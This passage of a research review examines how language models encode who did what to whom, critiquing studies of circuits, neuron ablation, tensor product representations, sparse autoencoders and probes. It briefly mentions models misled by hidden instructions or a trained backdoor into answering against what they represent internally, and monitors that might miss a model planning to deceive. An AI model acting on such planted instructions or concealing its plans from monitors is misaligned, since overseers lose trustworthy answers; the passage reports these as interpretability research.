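They interpret this to mean that models reuse similar parts but connect them differently. They add that the larger models' circuits have a similar overall shape, as measured by the eigenvalues of their connection graphs, but give no figure for unrelated circuits for comparison.

The overlap in parts depends on how one matches parts across models. The paper's formula compares the two lists, and the paper describes no matching procedure, so the researchers apparently matched parts by layer and number. For attention heads, such a match means very little, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Yao and colleagues examined ten training runs of Pythia 410M with different random seeds. At the end of training, a different head contributed most to agreement in each run.

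Feed-forward blocks, however, match almost automatically. Pythia 1B and Llama 1B both have 16 layers, so their blocks have the same 16 names. If both top-30 lists include all the blocks plus the input and output, they share 18 of 42 distinct items, a 43 per cent overlap, even if no heads match. Pythia 14M has only 30 heads and blocks, so a list of its top 30 parts contains nearly the whole model. The overlap figures are therefore poor evidence that models of different sizes and families develop the same mechanism for roles.

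### Switching off Agent and Time neurons

Griffiths and Musolesi's probing results left it unclear how much their small models learn about roles from ordinary text. They also looked for individual neurons that the models need to handle roles. They identified combinations of neurons whose activity differed between roles and selected the neurons that contributed most, up to 20 per layer. They then set the weights of one role's neurons to zero in the pretrained model, fine-tuned it on QA-SRL, and tested it on questions about that role. An automatic labeller assigned the roles, and Arg0 counted as Agent.

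Each published score corresponds to a whole number of correct answers out of 104 Agent questions or 41 Time questions. The table gives these counts alongside the changes in percentage points.

| | Tiny | Small | Base | Medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent score, change | −2.9 | −1.9 | +1.9 | +14.4 |
| Agent answers correct | 3 → 0 | 14 → 12 | 13 → 15 | 10 → 25 |
| Time score, change | −2.4 | −4.9 | −2.4 | −4.9 |
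| Time answers correct | 2 → 1 | 6 → 4 | 10 → 9 | 5 → 3 |

Griffiths and Musolesi conclude that Time neurons help models of every size, while Agent neurons help small models and interfere with larger ones. They suggest that larger models reorganise how they handle Agents and spread the processing over more neurons. Removing neurons for Location or Manner had little or no effect on the score for the same role.

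These numbers are too small to support that conclusion. Every Time result depends on one or two answers, and three of the four Agent results depend on two or three. Each result also comes from a single fine-tuning run, so ordinary variation between runs could explain it.

Only the gain of 15 answers in the largest model is big enough to need an explanation, and it may have little to do with Agents. Removing that model's Manner neurons raised its score on all questions by 4.6 points, almost as much as the 5.8 points from removing its Agent neurons. The model also scored only 5.4 per cent overall in this test before any neurons were removed, which makes it hard to tell which parts help or interfere. It scored 65.8 per cent after full fine-tuning in the main experiment. Griffiths and Musolesi say the two figures come from different sets of questions, but that alone seems unlikely to explain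 such a large difference.

Their repeat experiments on GPT-2 and Pythia are much better. They froze each model, trained only the part that picks the answer, and then removed the neurons without further training. They also removed random neurons for comparison. The table shows the average change in the Agent score over five runs, in percentage points, with standard deviations for the Agent neurons.

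| Model | Agent neurons removed | Random neurons removed |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | −8.3 ± 1.3 | −0.4 |
| GPT-2 Small (124M) | −9.4 ± 2.1 | +0.1 |
| Pythia 160M | −1.5 ± 1.1 | +0.2 |
| GPT-2 Medium (355M) | −0.8 ± 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Pythia 410M | +0.5 ± 1.5 | +0.1 |

The selected neurons clearly matter in the two smallest models. In the larger models, their effect fades to about zero but doesn't reverse, although Griffiths and Musolesi in one passage describe the reversal as replicated. Time neurons don't help at every size either. Removing them lowered GPT-2 Medium's score by 3.9 points but GPT-2 Small's by only 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.7.

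The effect may fade in larger models because they spread the work over more neurons. It may also fade because removing at most 20 neurons per layer takes away a smaller share of a larger model. In the researchers' own models, 20 neurons are 3.9 per cent of a layer in the smallest and 0.7 per cent in the largest. Removing the same percentage from every model would help to separate the two explanations.

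The random controls show that these neurons matter more than others, but not that they are specific to Agents. Showing that would require checking that the model still answers questions about Themes and Recipients when these neurons are disabled. In the one model for which Griffiths and Musolesi show how the neurons are distributed across layers, Agent neurons are mostly in the first two, where they may respond to nouns and pronouns that often refer to people. Disabling a detector for such words would lower the Agent score even if the model had no Agent category.

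Griffiths and Musolesi disabled whole attention layers and feed-forward blocks one at a time. The number of these components needed to account for 80 per cent of the total effect on Agents rose from 2.3 of 4 in their smallest model to 21.3 of 48 in GPT-2 Medium. They interpret this as a shift from concentrated to distributed processing. But the share of components needed fell from 58 to 44 per cent, so processing was slightly more concentrated in the larger models relative to their size.

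### Compact circuits and distributed coding

The agreement study shows what stronger evidence for a compact circuit looks like. Yao and colleagues measure the agreement gap *G*, the average logarithm of the probability of the right verb form divided by that of the wrong one. They then test necessity by mean ablation and sufficiency by patching:

$$\text{Nec}(C) = \frac{G_b - G_{C \leftarrow \text{avg}}}{G_b}, \qquad \text{Suff}(C) = \frac{G_b - G_{C \leftarrow s}}{G_b - G_s}$$

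Here *b* is a sentence such as "The key to the cabinet", and *s* is the same sentence with "keys". The gap in Pythia 1B is +3.48 for *b* and −3.48 for *s*, because *G* always compares the verb that suits *b* with the one that suits *s*. Replacing the circuit's activity with its average leaves a gap of 0.76, so the circuit is 78 per cent necessary ((3.48 − 0.76) / 3.48). Inserting its activity from *s* moves the gap to −2.29, so the circuit is 83 per cent sufficient.

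This circuit consists of one attention head and 18 neurons. Ten neurons at the subject respond to plural nouns, the head carries this information to the end of the sentence, and the other eight neurons raise or lower the probability of particular verb forms. The circuit also works for sentence types that the researchers did not use to find it. On 80 sentences adapted from Wikipedia, it was 73 per cent necessary and 82 per cent sufficient. But adding an adverb such as "often" before the verb cut sufficiency to 42 per cent. A second head also carries some of the same information, and the researchers selected some neurons by hand.

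The circuit was larger when the model first learned agreement. At step 2,000, Yao and colleagues needed about 555 neurons at the subject to reach at least 50 per cent on both measures, but only about 31 at the end of training. The main head also changed, from one in layer 15 to one in layer 13, while accuracy stayed high. A mechanism can therefore go from distributed to compact during training without any obvious change in behaviour.

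Other work favours distributed coding. *Representational drift in a code model* (Wilam, 2026) tracked the 5 per cent of neurons that responded most to each of 169 elements of the Python programming language. These sets were still changing at the end of training, long after the model had stopped improving on the tokens that Python's grammar determines. At that point, removing a set identified early in training did no more measurable damage than removing random neurons, although a linear probe could still read the elements almost perfectly. If roles behave in the same way, a list of Agent neurons will describe one checkpoint rather than a lasting part of the model. *Where Do LLMs Compose Meaning?* (Aljaafari et al., 2026) also describes the way models combine words into larger meanings as fragmented rather than localised, which fits poorly with compact circuits for roles.

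The agreement circuit shows that Pythia 1B can carry one grammatical feature through very few parts. Roles are a harder case because "keys" is plural in any sentence, while Mary is a Recipient only in relation to a particular verb. None of the role experiments tests this relation well enough to show whether the mechanism behind it is confined to a few parts or spread across many.

Yao and colleagues' method would suit such a test. Researchers could swap the names in "John gave Mary a book. The person who has the book now is" and find the heads and neurons that change the answer. They could then patch the same parts in passive sentences and in sentences with "send" or "hand". If the answer changed only in active sentences with "give", describing those parts by word order and one verb would be enough.

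## Breaking hidden states into roles, fillers and sparse features

Attention heads and neurons are parts that engineers built into the model. Researchers can also break a hidden state into parts that nobody built in, by writing it as a sum of vectors that each stand for something. The simplest version has one vector per concept. The hidden state for "the chef saw the actor" would then be

$$h = e(\text{chef}) + e(\text{saw}) + e(\text{actor})$$

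If a hidden state were only a sum of concept vectors, "the chef saw the actor" and "the actor saw the chef" would have exactly the same hidden state, because the order of a sum makes no difference. A list of active concepts doesn't record which participant goes with which part of the event. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem.

Using a separate vector for every combination of word and role, such as chef-as-Agent and chef-as-Recipient, would require about 1.5 million vectors for 50,000 words and VerbNet's 30 or so roles, and nothing would connect the two vectors for chef.

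### One vector per word, one per role

A tensor product representation has one vector for each word, or filler, and one for each role. It binds them by multiplication and adds up the results:

$$h = \sum_i f_i \otimes r_i$$

Here $f_i \otimes r_i$ is a table of every number in the filler vector multiplied by every number in the role vector. Suppose that "chef" is (1, 2) and "actor" is (3, 1), and that the role of seer is (1, 0) and the role of the one seen is (1, 1). Leaving out the verb, "the chef saw the actor" becomes

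$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}3\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\2&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}3&3\\1&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}4&3\\3&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The reverse sentence gives a different table:

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\2&2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}4&1\\3&2\end{pmatrix}$$

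Simply adding the two word vectors would give (4, 3) for both sentences.

To find out who did the seeing, we need a vector whose product with the seer role is 1 and whose product with the other role is 0. Here that vector is (1, −1). Multiplying the first table by it gives (4 − 3, 3 − 1) = (1, 2), which is the chef. Multiplying the second table by it gives (4 − 1, 3 − 2) = (3, 1), which is the actor. This step, called unbinding, is exact as long as no role vector is a linear combination of the others.

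A real hidden state is a list of numbers, not a table. Researchers therefore write the table out as one long list and add a linear map *W* and an offset *b*:

$$h \approx W\,\mathrm{vec}\!\left(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\right) + b$$

They choose the role labels themselves and then learn *W*, *b* and all the filler and role vectors from a model's hidden states.

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed these representations in 1987 as a way for networks to encode symbolic structure. In 1990 he suggested that networks might one day learn them unaided. McCoy and colleagues first looked for them in trained networks in 2018. Their paper, *RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor Product Representations*, covers recurrent networks, an older type that processes a sequence one item at a time. According to *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, Soulos and colleagues showed in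 2020 that the analysis could find suitable roles by itself, and that researchers could use the result to edit a network's hidden states.

### Fitting subject, verb and object

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, applied the idea to 29,645 sentences of the form "the X will V the Y", using the roles subject, verb and object. X and Y are any of 77 occupations, and V is "see", "help", "visit", "teach" or "call". Zhang and McCoy fitted the last-layer hidden state at the full stop in three language models. They also fitted the output of three embedding models, which are trained to turn a whole sentence into one vector.

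On sentences not used for fitting, *R*² was 0.90 to 0.94 for the embedding models and 0.64 to 0.74 for the language models. Zhang and McCoy suggest that the language models fit less well because they were not trained to represent a whole sentence at its full stop. A moderate fit can still capture everything a network needs for its task. For one small recurrent network that reversed sequences of numbers, *R*² was only 0.83, but the network made no mistakes when the approximation replaced its hidden state.

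The equation also explains why several other methods work. One is vector analogy. Take the hidden state for "the doctor will see the student", subtract the one for "the doctor will help the chef", and add the one for "the lawyer will help the chef". The shared parts cancel, and what remains is close to "the lawyer will see the student". If hidden states are tensor products, the whole change is

$$W\,\mathrm{vec}\big((f_{\text{lawyer}} - f_{\text{doctor}}) \otimes r_{\text{subject}}\big)$$

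When Zhang and McCoy computed such differences from their fitted vectors instead of real hidden states, they found the right sentence among all 29,645 at least as often.

They derived probes in the same way. Their calculation approximately reverses *W*, unbinds a role and compares the result with each word's vector. These steps are linear, so they form a linear probe that needs no further training. On Qwen3-8B, the derived probe identified the subject in 99.7 per cent of sentences and the object in 98.3 per cent, compared with 99.9 per cent for trained probes. It did worse on the embedding model ModernBERT, where it identified 89.6 per cent of subjects and a trained probe identified 99.3 per cent.

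For activation patching, Zhang and McCoy used prompts such as "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the", which the model should complete with "linguist". Normal patching requires running the model on both this sentence and one about an actor. They ran the model on only one of the sentences and calculated the other hidden state by swapping the subject in their equation. Across all layers and 14 token positions, the effects of the two kinds of patching correlated at 0.9998 or higher in all three language models.

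### Grammatical slots or semantic roles?

Zhang and McCoy fitted only active sentences. The subject of "help", "visit", "teach" or "call" is the Agent, and is always the second word of the sentence. The subject of "see" would be an Experiencer in VerbNet, but it is also the second word. The role vector for "subject" could therefore represent a grammatical slot, a semantic role or a position in the word order, and the fit would be equally good.

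The patching prompts do include a passive, but that test is inconclusive. The second sentence already mentions the student, so a model could answer correctly by naming the other person.

A good fit doesn't show that a model combines words and roles systematically. The filler vectors have more dimensions (128 or 256) than the vocabulary has words (82), so the encoder can learn arbitrary, unrelated vectors for "chef" as subject and "chef" as object. It could then fit the data as well as a list of 159 separate vectors, one for each noun in each slot and one for each verb.

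Zhang and McCoy address this with a further test on the embedding models, in which they withheld some combinations of noun and role during fitting. Seven nouns never appeared as subjects, and seven others never appeared as objects. *R*² averaged 0.951 on sentences with the withheld combinations, compared with 0.973 on ordinary test sentences. This is evidence against a list of unrelated vectors, which would have no entry for a new combination. But part of the hidden state may record only that a professor is mentioned, and the encoder could learn that part from sentences with "professor" in the other role. A version that gave both nouns the same role would show how much of the fit this explains, but Zhang and McCoy don't report one.

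*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* contains a stricter test. McCoy, Soulos, Linzen and Smolensky trained a separate network to reproduce a sentence from the hidden state at its full stop, then gave that network tensor products in place of the hidden states. If *n* of a sentence's word-place combinations were missing from the fitting data, a method that captured the words but not their places would be right at most once in *n*! tries, or one in six for three combinations. Accuracy was well above this level in the middle layers of seven language models. This is good evidence that the models bind words to places systematically, but these sentences were also all in the active voice.

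In another experiment, the same researchers used sentences with varied grammar, including passives. Roles based on a word's position, counted from both ends of the sentence, consistently gave better approximations than roles based on its place in the grammatical tree. They conclude that the full stop mainly encodes word order. The test favours that answer, however, because a sentence counted as correct only if every word was in its original place. The researchers did not try semantic roles, which would be at an even greater disadvantage because they are the same in active and passive sentences.

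These models use other structure besides word order. McCoy and colleagues also edited hidden states while GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, rewrote sentences in another tense. Starting from "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted "polite" bound to the object and added "polite" bound to the subject. The model then behaved as if the economists were polite, and such edits worked 98 per cent of the time. In a follow-up, the edits had to be based on sentence structure to work reliably, and those based only on word order mostly failed.

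Editing the hidden states at a word was usually enough to change that word into another. Moving a word to a different role worked much less well unless the researchers also edited later tokens. GPT-OSS therefore seems to spread information about structure over many tokens, so that information is unlikely to be found in a single Agent neuron or Agent token.

A test of semantic roles would need equal numbers of active and passive sentences. If the model binds words to the Agent role, the same vector for "chef as Agent" should work in "The chef helped the actor" and "The actor was helped by the chef". If it binds words to the subject position, the vector from the first sentence should fit "The chef was helped by the actor". Researchers could judge each version by whether the model still answers correctly when asked who helped, a measure that does not depend on reproducing word order.

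### Sparse autoencoders

A tensor product analysis needs a list of roles at the start. Sparse autoencoders don't, so they offer a partial answer to the objection that researchers find only the categories they look for. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, describe the calculation in two steps:

$$z = \sigma(h W_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = z W_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}$$

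The first step turns the hidden state *h* into a list of feature activations *z*, and the second uses them to rebuild *h*. The list is usually much longer than *h*, but the function *σ* sets most of its entries to zero. Each feature's row of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction it adds to the rebuilt hidden state.

A common training objective is to minimise

$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_k |z_k|$$

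Without the second term, the network could just copy its input. That term penalizes every active feature, so the network has to find directions that recur across many texts. This helps because a model appears to encode more features than it has neurons, which leaves most neurons responding to several unrelated things. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) recommends the method for finding concepts that nobody has specified in advance. Linguists have already listed semantic roles, so sparse autoencoders may be more useful for finding categories missing from those lists.

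Researchers usually apply a sparse autoencoder to one token at a time, which avoids part of the binding problem. If a Recipient feature were active at "Mary" in "John gave Mary a book", its position would identify Mary as the recipient. In "Mary was given a book", a left-to-right model processes "Mary" before the words that show she is the recipient, so it would have to represent her role at a later token, where a Recipient feature alone would not identify her.

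Zhang and McCoy looked for features that combine a noun with a slot, such as chef-as-subject. They trained ordinary sparse autoencoders on the same "the X will V the Y" sentences and matched each feature to the combination it fitted best. They also trained supervised versions, assigning each feature a combination beforehand, and derived a third set of features from the tensor products. Their quality score is the probability that a feature is more active on a sentence with its combination than on one without it. The table gives the average score as a percentage.

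| Model | Ordinary | Supervised | Derived from tensor products |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 97.9 | 99.5 | 99.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 94.1 | 99.8 | 94.9 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 94.0 | 99.9 | 99.3 |
| EmbeddingGemma | 92.6 | 97.3 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 80.8 | 99.4 | 99.5 |
| ModernBERT | 72.5 | 100.0 | 99.8 |

These scores barely measure whether features distinguish roles. A feature that responds equally to "chef" as subject and as object would score 99.4 per cent as a detector of chef-as-subject, which is more than any of the ordinary sparse autoencoders achieved. This is because only one in 77 of the sentences in which the chef is not the subject has the chef as object, and the score counts those as ties. A useful score would compare only sentences that mention a chef.

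The derived features also rebuild the language models' hidden states with an *R*² of at least 0.98, while the tensor products they come from reached 0.64 to 0.74. The two figures are not comparable, because a sparse autoencoder receives the hidden state it has to rebuild and can adjust the strength of each feature, while the tensor product encoder receives only the three words and their slots.

Other projects, such as LinguaLens (2025, cited in *SAEVerbalizer*, 2026), use sparse autoencoders to study linguistic mechanisms in large language models more broadly. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) studies a simpler category than roles, but its method suggests how to test a feature for roles. It defines what a feature means by its effect on behaviour, measured as how likely the model is to produce a singular or a plural verb. By the same standard,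 a Recipient feature should affect whether the model names Mary or John as the person who now has the book. Boggust and colleagues' survey of features never led them to add an element for roles, which is a reason not to expect many such features.

### Features without a semantic description

Matching features to roles assumes that the features have describable meanings. Liu and Deng question whether many of them do. They use the model's weights to calculate which tokens a feature makes more likely and which tokens activate it, instead of collecting texts that activate it. They call a feature semantic if its ten strongest tokens have similar spellings and similar word vectors, and its effect is concentrated on a few tokens. One such feature promotes "Trust", "trusted" and "distrust".

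About a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models, averaged over layers, passed the version of the test based on which tokens a feature promotes. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share rose from almost none in the first layers to over half in the last. Llama's early features mostly recognise input tokens, so they pass the other version of the test, which is based on what activates a feature.

The semantic features affect the output as predicted. Liu and Deng switched off 100 of them in each of several layers and measured how much the score of each feature's top token changed. The median change ranged from 0.8 to 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for other features of the same strength.

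The three quarters of features that fail Liu and Deng's criteria may still be meaningful. Liu and Deng set each of their three thresholds at the median for one layer, so at most half of that layer's features could pass, whatever they meant. The criteria also test for words rather than concepts, so a feature for Recipients that promoted "Mary", "him" and "committee" would fail because those words are spelled differently.

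Their method is more useful for studying roles because it also calculates how a feature changes the queries and keys of attention heads in the next layer. A feature at "gave" might not promote any particular word but still make "gave" attend more to the giver, or make later tokens attend more to "gave". A description based on the texts that activate the feature would leave this out. If models handle roles mainly by controlling where attention goes, researchers should look for role features among those that Liu and Deng classify as non-semantic.

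In *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, Girrbach and Akata (2025) derive the training objective for a sparse autoencoder from a type of topic model, which treats each text or image as a mixture of themes. They interpret features as thematic components rather than directions for steering a model. This interpretation would suit frames better than roles, because a theme of buying and selling could resemble FrameNet's commercial transaction frame but would have no slots for the Buyer and the Seller.

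### Do features have meanings of their own?

Philosophers disagree about whether the meaning of a word has parts. In *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, Grindrod (2026) considers two accounts of meaning in language models. On the holist account, a word's meaning comes from its relations to other words. Its position in the model's vector space matters only because it determines which words are close by. "King" could therefore have the same meaning in two models with completely different vectors if it had the same neighbours in both.

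Sparse features suggest the opposite account, in which "king" is a combination of features such as masculine, royal and leader. Researchers have found millions of features and can often change a model's output by strengthening one. In 2024, researchers strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude until its output kept returning to the bridge and described Claude as the bridge itself. Grindrod notes that such steering is artificial, because it pushes features to levels they would not normally reach. He argues that holism can still be true if models have such features, provided that the features are countable.

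Semantic roles depend on this debate less than one might expect. Fillmore defined a frame holistically, as a system of concepts in which nobody can understand one without the rest. A Buyer exists only in relation to a Seller, some Goods and some Money. A feature labelled "Buyer" that had no systematic relation to features for the other three would be a poor match for the frame element, even if it were active on the right words. Testing single features against single labels therefore leaves out much of what FrameNet claims. A better test would be to strengthen a Buyer feature and check whether the model also begins to treat another participant as the Seller.

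### A list of concepts without roles

Dawlah and colleagues tested directly whether one kind of sparse description includes roles. They used a method that Gurnee and colleagues introduced in July 2026. It assigns each token in the vocabulary a direction in the hidden state, and moving the hidden state in that direction makes the model more likely to output that token. A few of these directions can describe part of the hidden state. Gurnee and colleagues call this part a "workspace" and suggest that it contains what the model could put into words.

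Dawlah and colleagues wrote each hidden state as a combination of at most 16 token directions plus a remainder. They then trained probes on each part to predict whether a given person was the agent. The table gives the probes' accuracy at the final token, in per cent. Guessing would score 50.

| Part of the hidden state | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hidden state | 98.9 | 97.5 | 97.8 |
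| Remainder | 98.4 | 94.9 | 97.4 |
| 16 random directions | 64.3 | 58.9 | 59.0 |
| Token directions | 58.7 | 57.3 | 57.4 |

Probes recovered less information about roles from the token directions than from random ones. Probes that could multiply pairs of numbers did no better, although they might be needed if the model binds roles to fillers by multiplication. In Gemma-3-27B-IT, the strongest directions included those for "noun" and "Passive", so this part of the hidden state reflects some grammar but very little about who did what to whom. A program that monitored a model's plans through these directions might not distinguish the model planning to deceive the user from the user planning to deceive the model.

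Removing the token directions gave less consistent results. When Dawlah and colleagues removed the ten strongest directions at the person's own token, Gemma-3-27B-IT's accuracy on questions about who acted fell from 99.0 to 74.0 per cent. The model could still identify which person matched a description of a job, so the removal had not simply destroyed its ability to tell people apart. Qwen's accuracy barely changed. The smaller Gemma's fell from 88.3 to 73.6 per cent, but Dawlah and colleagues set this result aside because the two kinds of question were not equally difficult for that model. Their conclusion that the damage occurs in only one model is therefore less certain than it sounds. A model can need part of its hidden state to answer questions about roles even when a probe finds no roles there.

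### Reading out who stands in which relation

Propositional probes aim to recover whole statements from a model's hidden states. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025) give the example "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist," from which the probes should produce WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist). The probes first identify the name or job at each token, then use a subspace of the hidden states to match names to jobs. Without this matching, a list of features would contain two names and two jobs but not show who has which job.

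Feng and colleagues trained the probes on simple template sentences, but the probes also worked when the same facts were rewritten as short stories or translated into Spanish. This is better evidence of generality than most role probes have, although the set of possible relations and properties was small and fixed. The probes also stayed accurate when instructions hidden in the text, a backdoor trained into the model, or gender stereotypes led the model to give answers that did not match the text. In those cases the model apparently represented the right information but did not use it in its answer.

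The method has to read many tokens because a single hidden state may not contain the whole situation. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) gives a language model a description of objects moving in and out of seven boxes. Probes on the final token of Llama 3.1 70B could not consistently recover the contents of all the boxes. The good results from the full stop after "the chef will see the actor" may not extend to longer texts, because the hidden state there only has to encode three changing words.

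The jobs in Feng and colleagues' example are also an easy case for binding. A probe only needs to group Greg with the nurse, because it is already clear which is the person and which is the job. In a reversible sentence such as "the chef saw the actor", grouping the two people into the same event does not show who saw whom. To produce Saw(chef, actor) rather than Saw(actor, chef), a probe would also need to recover each person's role.

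## Building role and frame labels into a model or its explanations

Researchers can also build role and frame labels into a system rather than look for them in an existing one. They can supply labels during training, rearrange a model's vectors so that each role has its own region, or build a frame-based program around the model. Such designs show how readable a system can become in terms of roles and frames, and the trade-offs involved, but they are weak evidence about unaltered models.

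### Adding semantic graphs to RoBERTa

*Infusing Finetuning with Semantic Dependencies* (Wu, Peng and Smith, 2020) measured how easily a probe could read predicates and arguments from RoBERTa, then supplied the same information to the model from outside. The labels came from DM, a scheme that turns a sentence into a graph in which arrows connect related words and each arrow has one of 59 labels. In a sentence about a technique that is impossible to apply to certain crops, DM links "apply" directly to "technique" and "crops", while a grammatical tree links it to them only through other words.

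The probe was linear and took RoBERTa's frozen hidden states as input. Unlike the probes of Tenney and colleagues, it had to find the related words itself and build the whole graph. Wu and colleagues compared it with a full parser whose training could also change RoBERTa's weights, and made the same comparison for grammatical dependencies. The scores are percentages of correctly labelled links for syntax and F1 for semantics.

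| | Syntax: probe | Syntax: full parser | Gap | Semantics: probe | Semantics: full parser | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | 81.7 | 95.2 | 13.5 | 70.7 | 94.2 | 23.5 |
| RoBERTa-large | 77.7 | 95.3 | 17.6 | 67.7 | 94.4 | 26.7 |

The gap is about ten points wider for semantics in both models. The difference is starker on whole sentences. With RoBERTa-base, the probe got every link and label right in 13.9 per cent of sentences for syntax but only 3.1 per cent for semantics, while the full parser did so in about half of sentences for both. Wu and colleagues conclude that pretraining does not make semantics as easy to recover as syntax. Their method may explain some of the difference, because an algorithm forced the syntactic output into a tree, which can correct errors, while the probe decided on each semantic link separately.

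They then added the graphs during fine-tuning. An external parser draws the DM graph for a sentence, RoBERTa computes its hidden states, and a graph network passes information along the arrows before a classifier gives the answer. In its standard form, such a network updates the vector of word *i* as follows:

$$h_i' = \sigma\Big(W_0 h_i + \sum_{r} \sum_{j \in N_r(i)} \frac{1}{|N_r(i)|} W_r h_j\Big)$$

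Here $N_r(i)$ is the set of words connected to word *i* by an arrow with label *r*. Each label has its own matrix $W_r$, so the network can use different weights for the word naming who applies a technique and the word naming the technique.

On GLUE, a set of language tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, the graphs consistently raised the scores of both RoBERTa models. The gains were larger with less fine-tuning data, and versions that did not use the full labelled graph helped less. The method adds 3 to 118 million parameters to RoBERTa-base's 125 million, and the model then takes 1.41 to 1.79 times as long to run. A lighter version uses the graphs only in training, so it runs at the original speed and keeps some of the benefit.

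So semantic labels helped a model that had already been trained on a great deal of text. But the parser was trained on sentences that linguists had annotated by hand, and part of the gain may come from those annotations. The full version also depends on a graph that a separate program produces, so its success can't show that RoBERTa builds one internally.

### A space organised by roles and words

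Yingji Zhang's doctoral thesis, *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* (2026), goes further by trying to represent roles in the model's own vectors. It brings together several papers, most of them about sentence autoencoders, which compress a sentence into one vector and then rebuild the sentence from it. In the main model, Optimus, BERT produces the vector and GPT-2 turns it back into words. GPT-2 gets all its information about the sentence from that vector, which has only 32 numbers in most of these experiments, so changing the numbers changes the sentence.

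The sentences are short science statements such as "animals require oxygen for survival". A role labeller from the AllenNLP software library assigns PropBank roles, and Zhang pairs each role with the word that fills it. The example above contains the pairs ARG0-animals, PRED-require and ARG1-oxygen, among others. All sentences that share a pair form a cluster. In theory, these pairs are a form of filler-role binding, but the experiments use whole sentence vectors, not separate vectors for words and roles.

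Zhang proposes that each cluster occupies a convex cone. If a cone contains the vectors *u* and *v*, it also contains *αu + βv* for any positive numbers *α* and *β*. Adding the vectors of two sentences about what animals require should therefore give another sentence with animals as ARG0. One such sum, with small random changes, produced "animals eat plants" and "animals produce milk". But for some role-word pairs, fewer than half of the sums kept the shared role and word. Zhang attributes this to the small number of sentences per pair. However, the sum of two vectors in a convex cone always stays in the cone, so either the clusters aren't convex cones or the decoder is unreliable.

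### From "causes" to "means"

To move a sentence between clusters, Zhang trained a decision tree to tell sentences with "cause" from sentences with "mean". Each branching point tests one number in the vector, for example whether number 21 is at most −0.035. A program finds the shortest path from one cluster to the other and changes the numbers along it, decoding the vector after each change.

One run began with "fire causes chemical change" and passed through "smoke can cause harm to organisms" and "fire destroys material". The eighth change produced "fire means chemical change", which differs from the starting sentence only in its verb. Later changes gave "waste means igneous metal" and finally "fire is corrosive", which contains neither verb. Of 100 sentences that initially contained "cause", 71 ended up with "mean".

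The tree itself classified 87 per cent of sentences correctly for these two verbs. Its accuracy was only 58 per cent when separating conditional statements from simple ones, which is close to guessing if the two are equally common. When separating "water" from "something" as ARG1, its accuracy was 95 per cent but its recall (the share of a class that the tree finds) was 48 per cent. This is possible only if one class was much more common than the other, in which case the high accuracy means little.

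### Training a network to pull the clusters apart

Because the clusters overlapped, Zhang added an invertible network, which transforms a vector and can undo the change exactly. Each of its layers splits the vector into two halves, *a* and *b*. It keeps *b* unchanged, uses it to compute a scale *s* and a shift *t*, and replaces *a* with *sa + t*. If *a* is 2, *s* is 3 and *t* is 1, the result is 7. Since *b* has not changed, the network can compute *s* and *t* again and recover *a* as (7 − 1) / 3 = 2. These layers alternate with others that reorder the vector's numbers, so that the network transforms all of them.

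The autoencoder stays frozen while the invertible network *T* learns. Written in the usual form for such networks, the loss for a sentence vector *h* in cluster *c* is

$$\mathcal{L}(h) = \frac{\lVert T(h) - \mu_c \rVert^2}{2s^2} - \log\left|\det \frac{\partial T}{\partial h}\right|$$

The first term pulls the sentence towards $\mu_c$, the centre of its cluster. The second stops the network from shrinking all sentences to a single point. The variance $s^2$, which is unrelated to the scale above, is 0.4. In the version without labels, the centre is zero and the variance is one for every sentence, so the network gets no information about which sentences belong together.

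The table shows how often a simple classifier put a sentence in the right cluster by looking at its nearest neighbours, in per cent.

| Clusters | Optimus | Invertible network, no labels | Invertible network, with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARG0: human, animal, plant, something | 97.2 | 93.8 | 97.9 |
| ARG1: food, oxygen, sun, water | 93.4 | 91.4 | 95.4 |
| Predicate: is, are, cause, require | 91.1 | 86.9 | 92.2 |
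| "Animal" as ARG0, ARG1 or ARG2 | 96.0 | 95.8 | 96.7 |
| Predicate: are, cause, require, original sentences only | 85.8 | 83.7 | 96.5 |

Training with labels gave the best result every time, but it beat Optimus by two points or less in the first four rows. For those rows, Zhang had enlarged the clusters with sentences that Optimus generated from points near existing ones, keeping only sentences in which the labeller found the right pair. This may have made the clusters easy to separate from the start. Without generated sentences, training with labels raised the score by almost 11 points.

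Most of these comparisons test words at least as much as roles. To tell ARG0-animal from ARG0-plant, a classifier mainly needs to detect which noun is present. Only the fourth row keeps the noun the same and changes its role, and there the labels added 0.7 points. Even that result may not reflect who did what to whom. "Animal" is typically ARG2 in statements like "a bird is a kind of animal" and ARG0 in statements like "animals require food", so a classifier can often infer the role from the verb alone.

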